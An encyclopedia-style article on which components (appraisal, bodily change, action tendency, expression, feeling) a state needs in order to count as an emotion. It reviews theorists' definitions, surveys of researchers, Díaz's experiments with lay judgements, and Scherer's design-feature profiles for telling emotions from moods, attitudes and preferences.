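# Which components make an emotion: the demarcation problem for componential definitions

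## The five components of emotion and the question of which are required

Emotions such as fear, anger and joy involve several kinds of change in a person at about the same time. Something seems important to the person, the body changes, an urge to act arises, the face and voice shift, and the person has a conscious experience. Psychologists and philosophers call these changes the components of emotion. A componential definition explains what an emotion is by naming some or all of them. The demarcation problem for such definitions is to determine which components a state must have to count as an emotion, and whether having them is enough. Theorists have argued about this since the 1880s, although few dispute that a typical emotion has such components.

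### One episode of fear

Suppose a hiker finds a grizzly bear on the path, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018). The hiker takes the bear to be dangerous. This is the appraisal, the evaluation of an event for its bearing on one's goals or concerns, and it may be automatic and unconscious. The bodily change is a rise in heart rate and blood pressure. The action tendency is the inclination to get away, whether or not the hiker has started to move. The expression is raised upper eyelids, a dropped jaw and lips stretched sideways. The fifth component is the feeling, which here means only the conscious experience of being afraid.

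The number five is partly a matter of bookkeeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a sixth item, the narrowing of attention onto the bear, which other authors would file under information processing. Running away has no settled place either. Moors (2017), in *Integration of Two Skeptical Emotion Theories*, puts actual flight together with the startled face in a single component of overt behaviour, and keeps the tendency to flee separate. The psychologist Klaus Scherer (2005), in *What are emotions?*, names only facial and vocal expression at that point. Scherer also ties each component to a subsystem of the organism and to a function:

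| Component | Subsystem, and where it mainly runs | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | Information processing (central nervous system) | Evaluating objects and events |
| Bodily change | Support (central nervous system, hormonal system, autonomic nerves to heart, gut and glands) | Regulating the system |
| Action tendency | Executive (central nervous system) | Preparing and directing action |
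| Expression | Action (somatic nerves to the muscles) | Communicating reactions and intentions |
| Feeling | Monitor (central nervous system) | Monitoring internal state and dealings with the environment |

All five subsystems also operate when a person is not having an emotion. Climbing stairs speeds up the heart, people smile out of politeness, and someone checking whether there is milk in the fridge is evaluating something. Scherer accepts that the subsystems run independently much of the time, and proposes that their coordination is what distinguishes emotion. Whether or not that proposal is right, demarcation is hard because none of the components in the table is unique to emotion.

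On Scherer's account, expression, bodily arousal and feeling have been on the list of components longest. Action tendencies became a separate component only after componential theorists, above all the psychologist Nico Frijda, argued for them in the 1980s. Theorists still agree least about appraisal, because many prefer to treat emotion and cognition as two separate systems that interact. Some of this disagreement is about what "cognition" means. Moors (2009), in *Theories of emotion causation*, points out that the word can cover anything mental, only what is propositional, or only what is non-automatic. A theorist who uses the broad meaning will find cognition in the hiker's fear far more readily than one who means deliberate thought.

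Confusing "feeling" with "emotion" has caused worse trouble. Scherer thinks that the American psychologist and philosopher William James, in *What is an Emotion?* (1884), was really asking what a feeling is, and that the long debate that followed grew largely out of this substitution. Moors's 2009 review uses "emotional episode" for everything from the stimulus, such as the sight of a bear, to the immediate consequences of the emotion, to leave open which part should be called "emotion".

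### Necessary, sufficient and jointly sufficient

A condition is necessary for membership in a class if every member meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is a member. Several conditions are jointly sufficient if everything that meets all of them is a member, even if none is sufficient alone. Moors uses the stock example of bachelors in *Demystifying Emotions*. Being a man and being unmarried are each necessary but not sufficient for being a bachelor, and together they are sufficient.

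If appraisal is necessary for emotion, then a hiker who did not evaluate the bear in any way, even unconsciously, did not have an emotional reaction to it. Some theorists use this test to exclude the startle reflex, the jump at a sudden bang, arguing that it bypasses evaluation. The claim that appraisal is sufficient is much stronger, because it implies that a hiker who registered the danger with a steady pulse, no urge to leave and no feeling would still have an emotion.

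A component is not necessary for emotion if a clear case of emotion lacks it, and a set of components is not sufficient if something that is clearly not an emotion has them all. Moors retells Frijda's well-known example against sufficiency, in which a piece of soap slips through someone's fingers in the shower. The person's action tendency changes, the change is reflected in feeling and in the body, and the person gropes for the soap. All five components are present, yet many theorists would be reluctant to call this an emotional episode. If they are right, the five components are not jointly sufficient. Theorists have suggested adding, among other things, that the event must affect a goal of some importance, or that the experience must be pleasant or unpleasant.

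How much the soap example proves depends on how weak an emotion can be. A theorist who treats the absence of emotion as zero on a scale of intensity could reply that losing the soap is an emotion, only a very weak one. This reply is consistent, but it counts a great many trivial events as emotions.

More generally, a list of parts falls short of a definition because different things can have the same parts. A hangover consists of a headache, nausea and a dry mouth, but a bout of flu may too, and Moors observes that telling them apart probably requires mentioning the drinking of the night before. An adequate definition of emotion might likewise have to say what caused the components, as well as which ones they are.

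### Describing a word and prescribing a concept

Counterexamples rely on clear cases, so it matters who decides which cases are clear. In *Descriptive and Prescriptive Definitions of Emotion*, Widen and Russell (2010) distinguish two kinds of definition. A descriptive definition captures how people use the everyday word "emotion". A prescriptive definition specifies a scientific concept, the set of events that a theory of emotion tries to explain. The objection that nobody would call a particular case fear can refute a descriptive definition, but for a prescriptive one it is only a drawback that better explanations may outweigh.

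Scientists have revised some everyday concepts and abandoned others. "Fish" used to cover whales and dolphins, until zoologists excluded them and ordinary speakers eventually did the same. "Force" first meant the muscular strain of pushing and pulling, and physicists kept the word but changed almost everything about the idea. Astronomers studied constellations for centuries, then stopped using the constellation as a scientific concept. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what should happen to "emotion". Widen and Russell place Rom Harré at one extreme, for holding that scientists should adopt the everyday concept, and Elizabeth Duffy at the other, for arguing in 1941 that they should stop using the term. The everyday concept is itself not very old. The historian Thomas Dixon (2017) notes in *Labels, Rationality, and the Chemistry of the Mind* that "the emotions" became a distinct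 psychological category only in the nineteenth century.

Most researchers start with a working definition and move towards a scientific one. Moors describes this process in four steps, using water as an example. Investigators first give a provisional description of what they want to explain, such as "the clear, odourless fluid that runs in rivers and falls from the sky". Next they propose an explanation, that water is H2O. Then they collect samples that fit the working definition and check their molecular structure. If the samples are H2O, that structure replaces the surface features as the scientific definition and is necessary and sufficient for being water. A working definition is usually descriptive and may be rough, whereas a scientific definition is prescriptive and should be exact. The process can also fail, as it did for air, which turned out to be a mixture, and Moors suspects that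 emotion is a similar case.

For emotion, the third step risks circularity. Classic theories, as Moors summarises them, start from a working definition on which emotions are fairly brief, involve intense bodily responses, and are highly pleasant or unpleasant. This definition already includes two of the five components. A researcher who uses it to select cases, and then finds bodily change in all of them, has learned nothing about whether bodily change is necessary. James openly restricted his cases in a similar way, saying at the start that he would consider only emotions with "a distinct bodily expression" and setting aside such things as the quiet delight of solving a problem. His thesis that emotion is the feeling of bodily changes therefore concerns a class he had selected by its bodily changes. That does not make the thesis false, but it cannot by itself show that an emotion without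 bodily change is impossible.

### What theorists have identified emotion with

*A Categorized List of Emotion Definitions, with Suggestions for a Consensual Definition* (Kleinginna and Kleinginna, 1981) collects 92 scientific definitions of emotion and 9 statements doubting that the concept is useful. Of these 101 entries, 67 mention feeling, 66 physiological mechanisms and 51 cognition. Definitions that stress several components made up 5 of the 38 entries from before 1970 and 27 of the 63 later ones. Kleinginna and Kleinginna favoured this broad type, but complained that most examples did too little to separate emotion from other psychological processes.

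Moors distinguishes the rival positions by which component or components each theorist equates with the emotion. The remaining components then count as its causes or consequences.

| Theorist | What the emotion is |
|---|---|
| James (1890) | Feeling |
| Watson (1919) | Bodily change outside the brain |
| Tomkins (1962) | An affect program, a mechanism in the brain |
| Frijda (1986) | Action tendency and feeling |
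| Izard (1972), Lang (1994) | Everything except the cognitive component |
| Zeelenberg and Pieters (2006) | Everything except overt behaviour |
| Clore and Centerbar (2004) | All the components |

The theorists' own words mostly support this. James wrote of the bodily changes that "our feeling of the same changes as they occur IS the emotion". John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, left feeling out. His 1924 definition, which Kleinginna and Kleinginna reprint, describes emotion as an inherited pattern of reaction, chiefly in the viscera and glands, and does not mention experience. Silvan Tomkins also chose something bodily, the affect program, which is a brain mechanism that evolved for one basic emotion, such as fear, and produces the responses typical of it.

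Other entries are harder to classify. Carroll Izard's 1971 definition lists electrochemical activity in the nervous system, activity of the face and body, and experience. It does not list appraisal separately, which is consistent with Moors's reading. But it describes the experience as having "immediate meaning and significance for the person", and Kleinginna and Kleinginna counted it among the definitions that mention cognition. Frijda is even harder to classify, because in the 2009 review Moors took the same 1986 book to equate emotion with action readiness alone, without feeling.

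A theorist who leaves a component out of the emotion in the table may still think that component is always present. For example, a theorist can exclude appraisal from the emotion and still hold that an appraisal precedes and causes every emotion. Among theories that give evaluation a central role, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes constitutive theories, on which the emotion is an evaluation, from causal theories, on which an evaluation causes the emotion. Two theorists could agree on everything that happened to the hiker, in what order and why, and still disagree about where in the sequence the emotion began. "Required" can mean required as a part or required as a cause, and an argument that a component is required in one sense does not show that it is required in the other.

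Experiments have done little to settle which components an emotion requires. According to Moors, researchers in the classic traditions have tested claims about what causes emotions, but not claims about what emotions are made of. For instance, they have tested whether harmful events produce fear when they are hard to control and anger when they are easy to control. It is unclear how they could test claims about what emotions are made of, since an experimenter who measures "fear" has already decided which components to measure.

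### Fear that nobody sees

The positions give different answers about particular people. For example, a passenger on an aeroplane in heavy turbulence thinks the plane may crash, has a pounding heart, badly wants to get off and feels terrified. But the passenger stays seated and keeps a calm face and an even voice for the sake of a small child in the next seat. Appraisal, bodily change, action tendency and feeling are all present, but expression is missing.

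On James's view, the terrified but outwardly calm passenger has an emotion because the passenger feels the bodily changes. James held that the "inward tension" of the muscles changes even when posture does not. Watson's view also counts this as an emotion, but because the viscera and glands have reacted, and the terror the passenger feels is irrelevant. Both of the components that Frijda requires, as Moors reads him in 2017, are present. Zeelenberg and Pieters had already left behaviour out, so the calm exterior does not rule out an emotion on their view. On Tomkins's view, the answer depends entirely on whether the fear program ran in the passenger's brain, which the calm face makes harder to judge from outside.

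Izard, Lang, and Clore and Centerbar count expression as part of the emotion. If every part is necessary, the passenger has most of the parts but no emotion. This conflicts with ordinary usage, since people who talk of hiding their fear mean that they are afraid. A defender could say that the expression is present after all, in muscle movements too slight to see, which would be worth checking with electrodes on the face. Or they could say that expression is a normal part of emotion but not an indispensable one, as a hand normally has five fingers but is still a hand with four. Scherer leaves room for this by asking for changes in "all or most" of the subsystems. Moors's list records what each theorist thinks an emotion consists of, but not whether all of it must be present every time. Until a theorist specifies that, the silent passenger cannot count for or against the theory.

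## What researchers and ordinary speakers count as an emotion

If theorists do not say which components an emotion must have, one remedy is to find out what other people count as an emotion. Since about 1980, several authors have collected researchers' views on what an emotion is, and others have tested when ordinary speakers will say that someone is afraid or angry.

### Collections and surveys of expert opinion

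Kleinginna and Kleinginna's 1981 collection of definitions is an imperfect survey of researchers, since 94 of its 101 entries come from books and 25 come from sources in introductory psychology. By their own account, they sorted the entries "unsystematically", in discussion with colleagues. Feeling appears in 47% of the entries from before 1970 and in 78% of the later ones. Cognition rose from 39% to 57%, a statistically weaker increase, and physiology and expressive behaviour changed less. Kleinginna and Kleinginna attribute these changes to a general shift in psychology towards subjective and cognitive language. If they are right, the increase in mentions of feeling reflects the vocabulary of the period more than any discovery about emotion.

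A definition can also mention a component without requiring it, as Kleinginna and Kleinginna's does with four components. They described emotion as a complex set of interactions, mediated by neural and hormonal systems, which "can" give rise to feelings, generate appraisals and other cognitive processes, activate bodily adjustments and lead to behaviour. Taken literally, the definition would include an episode that produced none of the four, as long as it could have produced them.

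Izard surveyed emotion scientists on this question and found no generally accepted definition, in results published in 2010. Harmon-Jones, Harmon-Jones and Summerell (2017), in *On the Importance of Both Dimensional and Discrete Models of Emotion*, quote and adopt the description of emotion in Izard's article. It says that emotion "consists of" neural circuits at least partly dedicated to it, response systems, and a feeling that motivates and organises thought and action. Emotion "may include" prior appraisals and expressions, and may motivate approach or avoidance. Of the five components, only feeling is plainly required, though bodily change presumably belongs under "response systems". Few appraisal theorists would accept that appraisal is optional.

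Widen and Russell interpreted the same survey more pessimistically. Asked about the future of the concept, the 26 scientists disagreed, but on average they leaned towards agreeing that "emotion" is ambiguous, that it has no status in science and that researchers should abandon it. Izard suggested working with specific emotions such as joy, anger and shame instead, but Widen and Russell expect those concepts to do no better. An average lean among 26 people is weak evidence of where the field is heading, though it does count against any claim that the field shares a definition.

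A larger survey gave a more cheerful result, largely because it asked about other things. Ekman, in *What Scientists Who Study Emotion Agree About*, reports on an email survey of 248 scientists in 2014, of whom 60% replied. Ekman chose them mainly for their publications in leading journals or their work for the journal *Emotion*, and included only those who used quantitative methods. James Russell, a well-known critic of Ekman's theory, checked the selection for bias and vetted the questions. Of those who replied, 88% saw compelling evidence that some aspect of emotion is universal. For particular aspects the figures were:

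| Aspect of emotion | Saw compelling evidence of universals |
|---|---|
| Signals in the face or voice | 80% |
| Events that trigger emotions | 66% |
| Physiology | 51% |
| Appraisal mechanisms | 44% |

Whether a component is universal across cultures is separate from whether it is necessary for emotion. Every emotion might involve an appraisal even if people in different societies appraise events differently. This evidence therefore does not rank expression above appraisal as a component of emotion.

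Ekman kept the survey to six questions with up to nine follow-ups, all with fixed answers, and none of the results concerns how to define emotion or which components it must have. The most relevant question was which of 18 emotion labels research had established. Ekman asked it only of the roughly three quarters of respondents who thought of emotions at least partly as discrete packages. Most of them chose anger (91%), fear (90%), disgust (86%), sadness (80%) and happiness (76%), while between 40% and 50% chose surprise and 9% chose pride. Presumably most of these scientists would call pride an emotion in conversation. They were judging the state of the evidence, so their answers don't show where they would draw the boundary of the category.

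Experts do largely agree on which components emotional episodes usually contain. Sander, in *Feelings, and the Multicomponential Approach to Emotions*, finds much the same list in three rival families of theory. Ekman, for basic emotion theory, describes a coordinated group of responses that includes expression, physiology, cognition and experience. Russell, who thinks that people construct emotions psychologically, lists facial movement, tone of voice, nervous activity, appraisal, behaviour and experience, among other things. Scherer's appraisal theory has the familiar five components. Such lists go back at least to James McCosh, who in 1880 named a motive, an idea, a conscious feeling and a bodily effect. But this agreement does not settle which components are necessary. Russell, for instance, describes the processes that produce the components of a particular episode, and leaves open whether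 any one component has to be present.

*Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025), by the neuroscientist Nicole Rust in The Transmitter, covers two recent efforts to examine why the disagreement persists. In the first, the Human Affectome project, more than 170 authors traced the disputes over terms to differences in the goals and assumptions behind the theories, and built a common framework from them. In the second, Rust asked 13 experts what researchers should do about their trouble communicating, so the replies are mostly proposals about language. One wanted a tiered glossary that starts from neural events lasting milliseconds and works up to everyday words. Another would separate emotions as functional states from the conscious experience of them. A third thought that researchers belong to two traditions that use the same words for different things, so no amount of data will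 settle the matter.

Rust's article also discusses a hard case, a puff of air to the eye. The puff is unpleasant and arousing, its effect outlasts it, and it sets off several behaviours, such as closing the eye and tearing up. Some researchers consider that enough for an emotion, and one of the 13 thought the label uncontroversial provided that the state also generalises across contexts. Others call it only an "affective state", because they reserve "emotion" for reactions that involve interpreting an event in its context. A tiger behind bars at the zoo, for example, does not frighten people. Both sides accept that the puff produces bodily change, behaviour and, in people, an unpleasant feeling. They disagree about whether it involves the right sort of appraisal, and whether an emotion needs one. Rust adds that "context" is poorly defined. Ketamine abolishes the negative reaction to the puff,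 and it is unclear whether that makes the reaction context-dependent.

### Definitions that set requirements

In *Toward a Working Definition of Emotion*, Mulligan and Scherer (2012) saw little hope that the affective sciences would agree on a definition, given the disciplines' traditions and the scholars' egos. They instead proposed a partial working definition, a list of elements justified from philosophy and psychology and meant as a litmus test for old and new theories. Because the definition is partial, if something that is clearly not an emotion had every element on the list, just as groping for soap in the shower has all five components, this would show only that the list needs additions.

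*The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions* (2025), published in a *Brain Sciences* special issue on defining emotion, proposes five conditions for being an emotion that are necessary and, "hopefully", jointly sufficient. It is by one of the psychologists behind the OCC model, an appraisal theory named after Ortony, Clore and Collins. The paper follows the example of the International Astronomical Union, which set three conditions for being a planet in 2006. Pluto did not meet all three.

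| Condition | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | The state is about something specific | Moods, and traits such as aggressiveness |
| Personal significance | The person cares about that thing | Reactions of indifference, as to losing a one-dollar bet |
| Valence | The state feels good or bad | Surprise, and wants |
| Conscious experience | The person is aware of the state | Unconscious emotions |
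| Insuppressibility | The person cannot normally start or stop it at will | Wants that a person can choose to ignore |

Most of these features are properties of a state, not parts of an episode. Feeling is the only one of the five usual components listed by name. Appraisal is included indirectly, as the source of intentionality. A man who is proud of saving a child from drowning has judged that he did so, and his pride is about whatever that judgement is about. The article excludes behaviour because it is merely frequent. It argues at more length against including bodily change and facial expression, suggesting that theorists think these are essential because they are common and conspicuous in intense emotions. But people smile and flush without emotion, and they feel quiet satisfaction at solving a hard puzzle without any noticeable bodily change.

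The condition of personal significance would presumably exclude dropping the soap. In the article's example, a person of modest means makes a bet that grows from one dollar to five hundred. An emotion appears when the prospect of losing starts to matter, much as water turns to ice when it gets cold enough. This is a reasonable way to treat trivial cases, but it needs a measure of how much a person cares that is separate from the strength of their reaction. Without one, researchers would be setting the threshold wherever they already think emotions begin.

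The case against requiring bodily change for emotion is less secure than it looks. The article fairly objects to James's selection of cases, but the puzzle-solver is a counterexample only for someone who already counts quiet satisfaction as an emotion. The article also cannot claim that James got the facts wrong, because it offers its own conditions as proposals for making the concept precise. It can argue that including mild cases brings the category closer to everyday thinking, and it does criticise a rival definition for departing from everyday thinking. But it does the same when this suits its own definition. If someone reports not having realised that they were angry until they sat down and thought, the article holds that they were not angry until then.

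Other contributors to the same issue define emotion differently. Peter Walla and colleagues, in *A Call for Conceptual Clarity*, define an emotion as an observable behavioural response that communicates an inner feeling. Under this definition, the terrified passenger who keeps a calm face and an even voice has a feeling but no emotion. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, defines emotions as the states that rewards and punishers bring about, which specifies a cause but none of the five components. Contributors to this one issue therefore treat expression as inessential to emotion, equate the two, or leave expression out of the definition.

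### When ordinary speakers attribute an emotion

In *What do people think is an emotion?*, Díaz distinguishes how typical a feature is of a category from how much weight it has in deciding what belongs to that category. Most pens are made of plastic, for example, but the plastic has little to do with why people call them pens. Many studies have asked people to describe their anger or joy, which measures typicality. In 1984, Beverley Fehr and James Russell found that typicality and weight can differ. Whether people considered a state such as anger an emotion was only weakly related to how far it showed the typical features of emotion, such as a faster heartbeat.

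Other studies that Díaz reviews asked people directly about the importance of different features of emotion. In one, people ranked feelings as the most important, ahead of cognitive and bodily changes. In another, Díaz borrowed a thought experiment from James and asked people to imagine a strong emotion, then take away all feelings of bodily change. James believed that nothing would be left, but most participants thought the emotion would remain. People's theories about their concepts may differ from how they apply those concepts, so Díaz ran four further experiments in which participants judged whether someone had an emotion.

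In the first experiment, participants read a story in which they leave for work and notice something in the street. The story then affirms or denies three features: that they see the situation as dangerous, that they feel their body trembling, and that they feel the urge to escape. Other versions covered anger, disgust, sadness and joy. Each participant read one version and rated the statement "You are afraid" (or angry, and so on) from 1 to 6. The second experiment was a preregistered replication in which some of the stories were about a man called Tom. The third combined bodily change and action tendency by describing Tom's body as "poised to get away", because an urge to flee may itself be a bodily preparation. The fourth put that description before the evaluation, in case evaluation had mattered most only because it came first. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that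 each feature explained.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Evaluation | Bodily change | Action tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | 27% | 7% | 5% |
| 2 | 339 | 15% | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 214 | 37% | 9% (merged with action tendency) | – |
| 4 | 268 | 44% | 8% (merged with action tendency) | – |

Evaluation consistently had the most weight, but most participants still attributed the emotion without it. In the second experiment, 73% did so when evaluation was explicitly absent from the story but the other two features were present. The figure was 82% when only bodily change was missing and 88% when only the action tendency was missing. Díaz concludes that ordinary speakers treat none of the three as necessary.

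Díaz also concludes that no single feature is sufficient, writing that most participants did not attribute an emotion based on one feature. But in the paper's own figures, 63% of participants attributed an emotion based on evaluation alone and 54% based on an action tendency alone. Only bodily change, at 33%, fell below half. The statistical test showed only that these shares were not reliably above 50%. With 339 participants split across eight combinations of features, each share rests on about 40 people, so the test result is weak evidence that evaluation is insufficient.

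Díaz excluded 99 of the first 303 participants for failing comprehension checks, mostly because they reported a feature that the story had denied. Of the 19 people in that experiment who attributed an emotion on bodily change alone, 13 said that the evaluation was present as well. Only 6 of 22 made the opposite mistake of adding a bodily change to an evaluation. Díaz compares this with how people reason about birds. People who are told that robins fly infer that they have wings, but having wings does not guarantee flight. On this reading, people take bodily changes and urges to depend on evaluations. The asymmetry appeared in all four experiments, though it was not statistically significant in the fourth. It does not show whether people consider evaluation part of the emotion or only its usual cause, since the second belief would be enough to explain why they fill it in.

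Participants judged whether someone had a specific emotion, such as fear, and never whether the person had an emotion of some kind. Somebody who reads about a trembling body and rejects "You are afraid" may still think that the person is upset in some other way, so the figures for single features could understate how readily people see emotion. The stories also did not vary feeling separately or vary expression at all. Participants read that they "feel" their body trembling and "feel" the urge to escape, so every bodily change or urge came with some experience of it. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about the separate roles of feeling and expression, two of the five components, one of which people had ranked first.

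### Typical components and required ones

Even if all 101 entries in the 1981 collection had mentioned all five components, each component might still be dispensable, just as a pen need not be plastic. To find out which components researchers require, a survey would have to describe cases that lack one and ask whether the emotion is still present, as Díaz did with ordinary speakers. Even a unanimous answer would establish only how researchers use the term. Astronomers settled what "planet" means by a vote, and *The Challenge of "Defining" Emotions* suggests that the International Society for Research on Emotion might do the same for "emotion". A vote would give researchers a shared definition, but it would not show that the states grouped under it have anything important in common.

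Ordinary usage may be too varied for any theory to fit. Scarantino (2012), in *How to Define Emotions Scientifically*, argues that every scientific theory of emotion or anger excludes something English speakers call by that name, or includes something they don't. For example, one theory treats anger as a social role that people take on to justify aggression. This fits the "wild pig" behaviour of the Gururumba of New Guinea, in which newly married men strained by new duties perform a ritual sequence of aggressive acts, and the elders then reduce those duties. But it doesn't fit a five-month-old who is furious at being held down. The infant does fit a theory of anger as a quick, automatic reaction that humans share with other animals. Scarantino describes the usual debate as an exchange of such counterexamples, in which each side dismisses or reinterprets the cases that don't fit its definition.

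If that is right, a theorist may keep a strict definition despite Díaz's results, but has to explain its advantage. Requiring all of an evaluation, a bodily change and an action tendency would exclude cases that 73% to 88% of participants in the second experiment accepted as fear, anger, disgust, sadness or joy.

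## Telling emotions from moods, preferences and attitudes

A strict definition might help separate emotions from states that resemble them. A person in a gloomy mood feels bad, takes a dim view of things and is inclined to stay at home. Someone who dislikes a neighbour thinks badly of the neighbour and tends to keep away. Both states have some of the five components, and neither is obviously an emotion. Scherer notes that researchers often call such states emotions anyway, and gives liking, loving, cheerful, contemptuous and anxious as examples. Scherer (2010), in *Theoretical approaches to the study of emotion in humans and machines*, similarly complains that people who build artificial agents use the word "affect" without defining it well. To address the problem, he gives each kind of state a profile of graded properties, which he calls design features.

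### A method from linguistics

The idea comes from the anthropological linguist Charles Hockett. To compare human language with other ways of communicating, Hockett (1960), in *The Origin of Speech*, looked for properties that could be "present or absent in any communicative system", whether of humans, animals or machines. Having a word for "sky" would not qualify, because gibbon calls do not involve words. Hockett settled on 13 features, including semanticity, which means that signals have fairly fixed links to things in the world. A gibbon's danger call has this feature. A dog's panting lacks it because, although other dogs may learn from the panting that the dog is hot, panting is part of being hot and not a signal for it. Another feature is displacement, the ability to communicate about things far away in space or time. Bees have it, because they dance about nectar that is somewhere else,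 but gibbons seem to lack it.

Hockett then rated eight systems, among them cricket sounds, stickleback courtship, gibbon calls and instrumental music. Only language had all 13 features, although gibbon calls had nine of them. Requiring all 13 is too strict a test for language, because the first feature is the use of voice and hearing, which sign languages do without. In *Beyond Hockett's 'Design Features of Language'*, Pleyer, Perlman and colleagues give sign language as one reason to rethink the list. They also object to describing language by a static set of features when it is continuously changing.

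Scherer adopted Hockett's method without the rule. His features come in degrees, and he does not say how high a state must score, or on how many features, to be an emotion. *Theory convergence in emotion science is timely and realistic* (Scherer, 2022) explains that presence or absence would not work as a test because people always have some thoughts, some physiological state and some muscle activity. An emotional episode is instead marked by how far these rise above their usual level.

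### The eight features

In 2005 Scherer derived the features from his definition of emotion. Under this definition, most of the organism's subsystems change together because the person has evaluated an event as relevant to a major concern.

Event focus is the degree to which a particular event brings about the state. The event may be a bear appearing, the person's own behaviour, as in guilt, or something internal, such as a memory or a sudden hormonal change. Scherer contrasts event-focused states with those that are not tied to any event, result from a strategic decision or are permanent features of the person.

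Two features concern appraisal. Intrinsic appraisal evaluates a thing by innate preferences, such as for sweet tastes, or learned ones, such as for bittersweet food, regardless of what the person currently needs or wants. Transactional appraisal evaluates an event by how it bears on the person's current needs and goals. Someone trying to lose weight may appraise the arrival of a cake as intrinsically good but transactionally bad.

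Synchronization is the coordination of changes across the subsystems. Scherer reasons that an important event interrupts what the person was doing, so most of the subsystems have to contribute to a coordinated response. Rapidity of change is how quickly the state changes when the person learns something new or reconsiders, as when the hiker's bear turns out to be a tree stump. Behavioural impact includes the interruption of current activity, the new goals and plans that follow, and the effect of the person's expression on other people.

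Intensity is the strength of the responses and of the experience, and duration is how long the state lasts. Scherer expects emotions to be brief, because staying mobilised would exhaust the organism and make its behaviour less flexible.

The table gives Scherer's 2005 profiles, which use ratings of very low (VL), low (L), medium (M), high (H) and very high (VH). The ratings are Scherer's own assumptions about what is typical of each kind of state, not measurements.

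| Feature | Preferences | Attitudes | Moods | Affect dispositions | Interpersonal stances | Aesthetic emotions | Utilitarian emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event focus | VL | VL | L | VL | H | H | VH |
| Intrinsic appraisal | VH | L | M | L | L | VH | M |
| Transactional appraisal | M | L | L | VL | L | L | VH |
| Synchronization | VL | VL | L | VL | L | M–H | VH |
| Rapidity of change | VL | L | M | VL | VH | H | VH |
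| Behavioural impact | M | L | H | L | H | L | VH |
| Intensity | L | M | M | L | M | L–M | H |
| Duration | M | H | H | VH | M | L | L |

### Five kinds of state that are not emotions

A preference is a fairly stable like or dislike. Someone who can't stand coriander finds the taste unpleasant whether hungry or full, which is why Scherer rates preferences so high on intrinsic appraisal. Tasting it produces a mild bad feeling and a tendency to push the plate away, but no strong, coordinated bodily reaction.

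An attitude is an enduring set of beliefs and predispositions towards a thing, a person or a group. Social psychologists usually divide attitudes into a belief, a positive or negative affect, and a tendency to approach or avoid, so an attitude contains something close to three of the five components. A voter who hates a politician has all three, but still hates the politician while asleep or washing the dishes, when nothing is happening that could count as an episode. Meeting or thinking about the politician only makes the attitude more salient.

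Scherer also classes love as an attitude, with a very strong positive affect, and admits that this "may seem prosaic". He does so because loving someone seems to be a long-term disposition rather than a brief feeling. A man who has loved his wife for thirty years still loves her while he is busy with something else. The joy he feels when she comes home from a trip is an emotion, which on Scherer's account his love made more likely. But people also talk about feeling love at a particular moment, and Scherer's own software for sorting feeling words has a category called "feeling love". Since "love" can name either the disposition or the passing state, classing it as an attitude is partly a decision about which one the word should name. Scherer can make that decision without denying that the passing state is an emotion.

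Moods, such as being cheerful or gloomy, are diffuse states that may last for hours or days. A person can wake up gloomy without knowing why, but it would be odd to be furious without knowing what about. Scherer writes that moods are generally of low intensity and have little impact on behaviour, but he rates their intensity as medium and their behavioural impact as high.

Affect dispositions are personality traits with an emotional core, such as being anxious, irritable or envious. An irritable person is easily irritated, but may not be irritated now. Scherer points out that "irritable" and "anxious" can describe a trait, a mood or an emotion, so researchers who use such words have to specify which they mean. Similarly, a depressed mood is quite normal, but always being depressed may be a sign of illness.

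An interpersonal stance is the manner a person adopts towards someone during an encounter, such as being polite, cold, supportive or contemptuous. It may develop spontaneously, or the person may choose it. A hotel receptionist who turns icily polite with a rude guest has adopted a stance but may feel little emotion. Stances can still be highly expressive. Scherer (2003), in *Vocal communication of emotion*, describes a study of real conversations between civil servants and the public in which listeners could still hear politeness after researchers distorted the recordings until the words were unintelligible.

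### Utilitarian and aesthetic emotions

Scherer divides emotions proper into two types. One type, utilitarian emotions, covers the ordinary emotions that researchers mostly study, such as anger, fear, joy, sadness, shame and guilt. He calls them utilitarian because they help people adapt to events that matter for their wellbeing. Fear prepares people to flee, grief gives them time to recover and reorient, pride strengthens their motivation, and guilt leads them to make amends.

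Aesthetic emotions include awe, wonder, fascination and being moved by music. They come from appreciating a thing's qualities for their own sake, and Scherer cites Kant's description of aesthetic experience as disinterested pleasure. Someone listening to a requiem is not judging whether it will satisfy a bodily need or advance a plan. The listener often gets goose pimples, shivers or moist eyes, but these responses are diffuse and do not prepare the body for any particular action.

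Aesthetic emotions do not fit Scherer's general definition of emotion very well. The definition requires a person to evaluate an event as relevant to a major concern, but Scherer says that relevance to the person's goals is absent from aesthetic emotions, or at least much weaker. He could answer that beauty is a major concern for many people. But then their transactional appraisal of a great painting, which concerns its relevance to their goals, should be higher than low.

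### Measuring the distance between profiles

In the 2003 paper, Scherer expected that a grid of this kind would let researchers distinguish the types "relatively clearly". One way to check this, which Scherer does not do, is to calculate how far each profile in the 2005 table lies from that of utilitarian emotions, the least disputed type. The calculation here converts his ratings to numbers from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), with 2.5 for low to medium and 3.5 for medium to high. It weights all eight features equally, which is the simplest choice, and adds up the absolute differences. For interpersonal stances, for example, event focus is 4 against 5 for utilitarian emotions, which adds 1 to the distance, and synchronization is 2 against 5, which adds 3.

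| Type of state | Event focus | Intrinsic appraisal | Transactional appraisal | Synchronization | Rapidity of change | Behavioural impact | Intensity | Duration | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal stances | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **11** |
| Aesthetic emotions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | **13** |
| Moods | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **15** |
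| Preferences | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | **21** |
| Attitudes | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | **21** |
| Affect dispositions | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | **25** |

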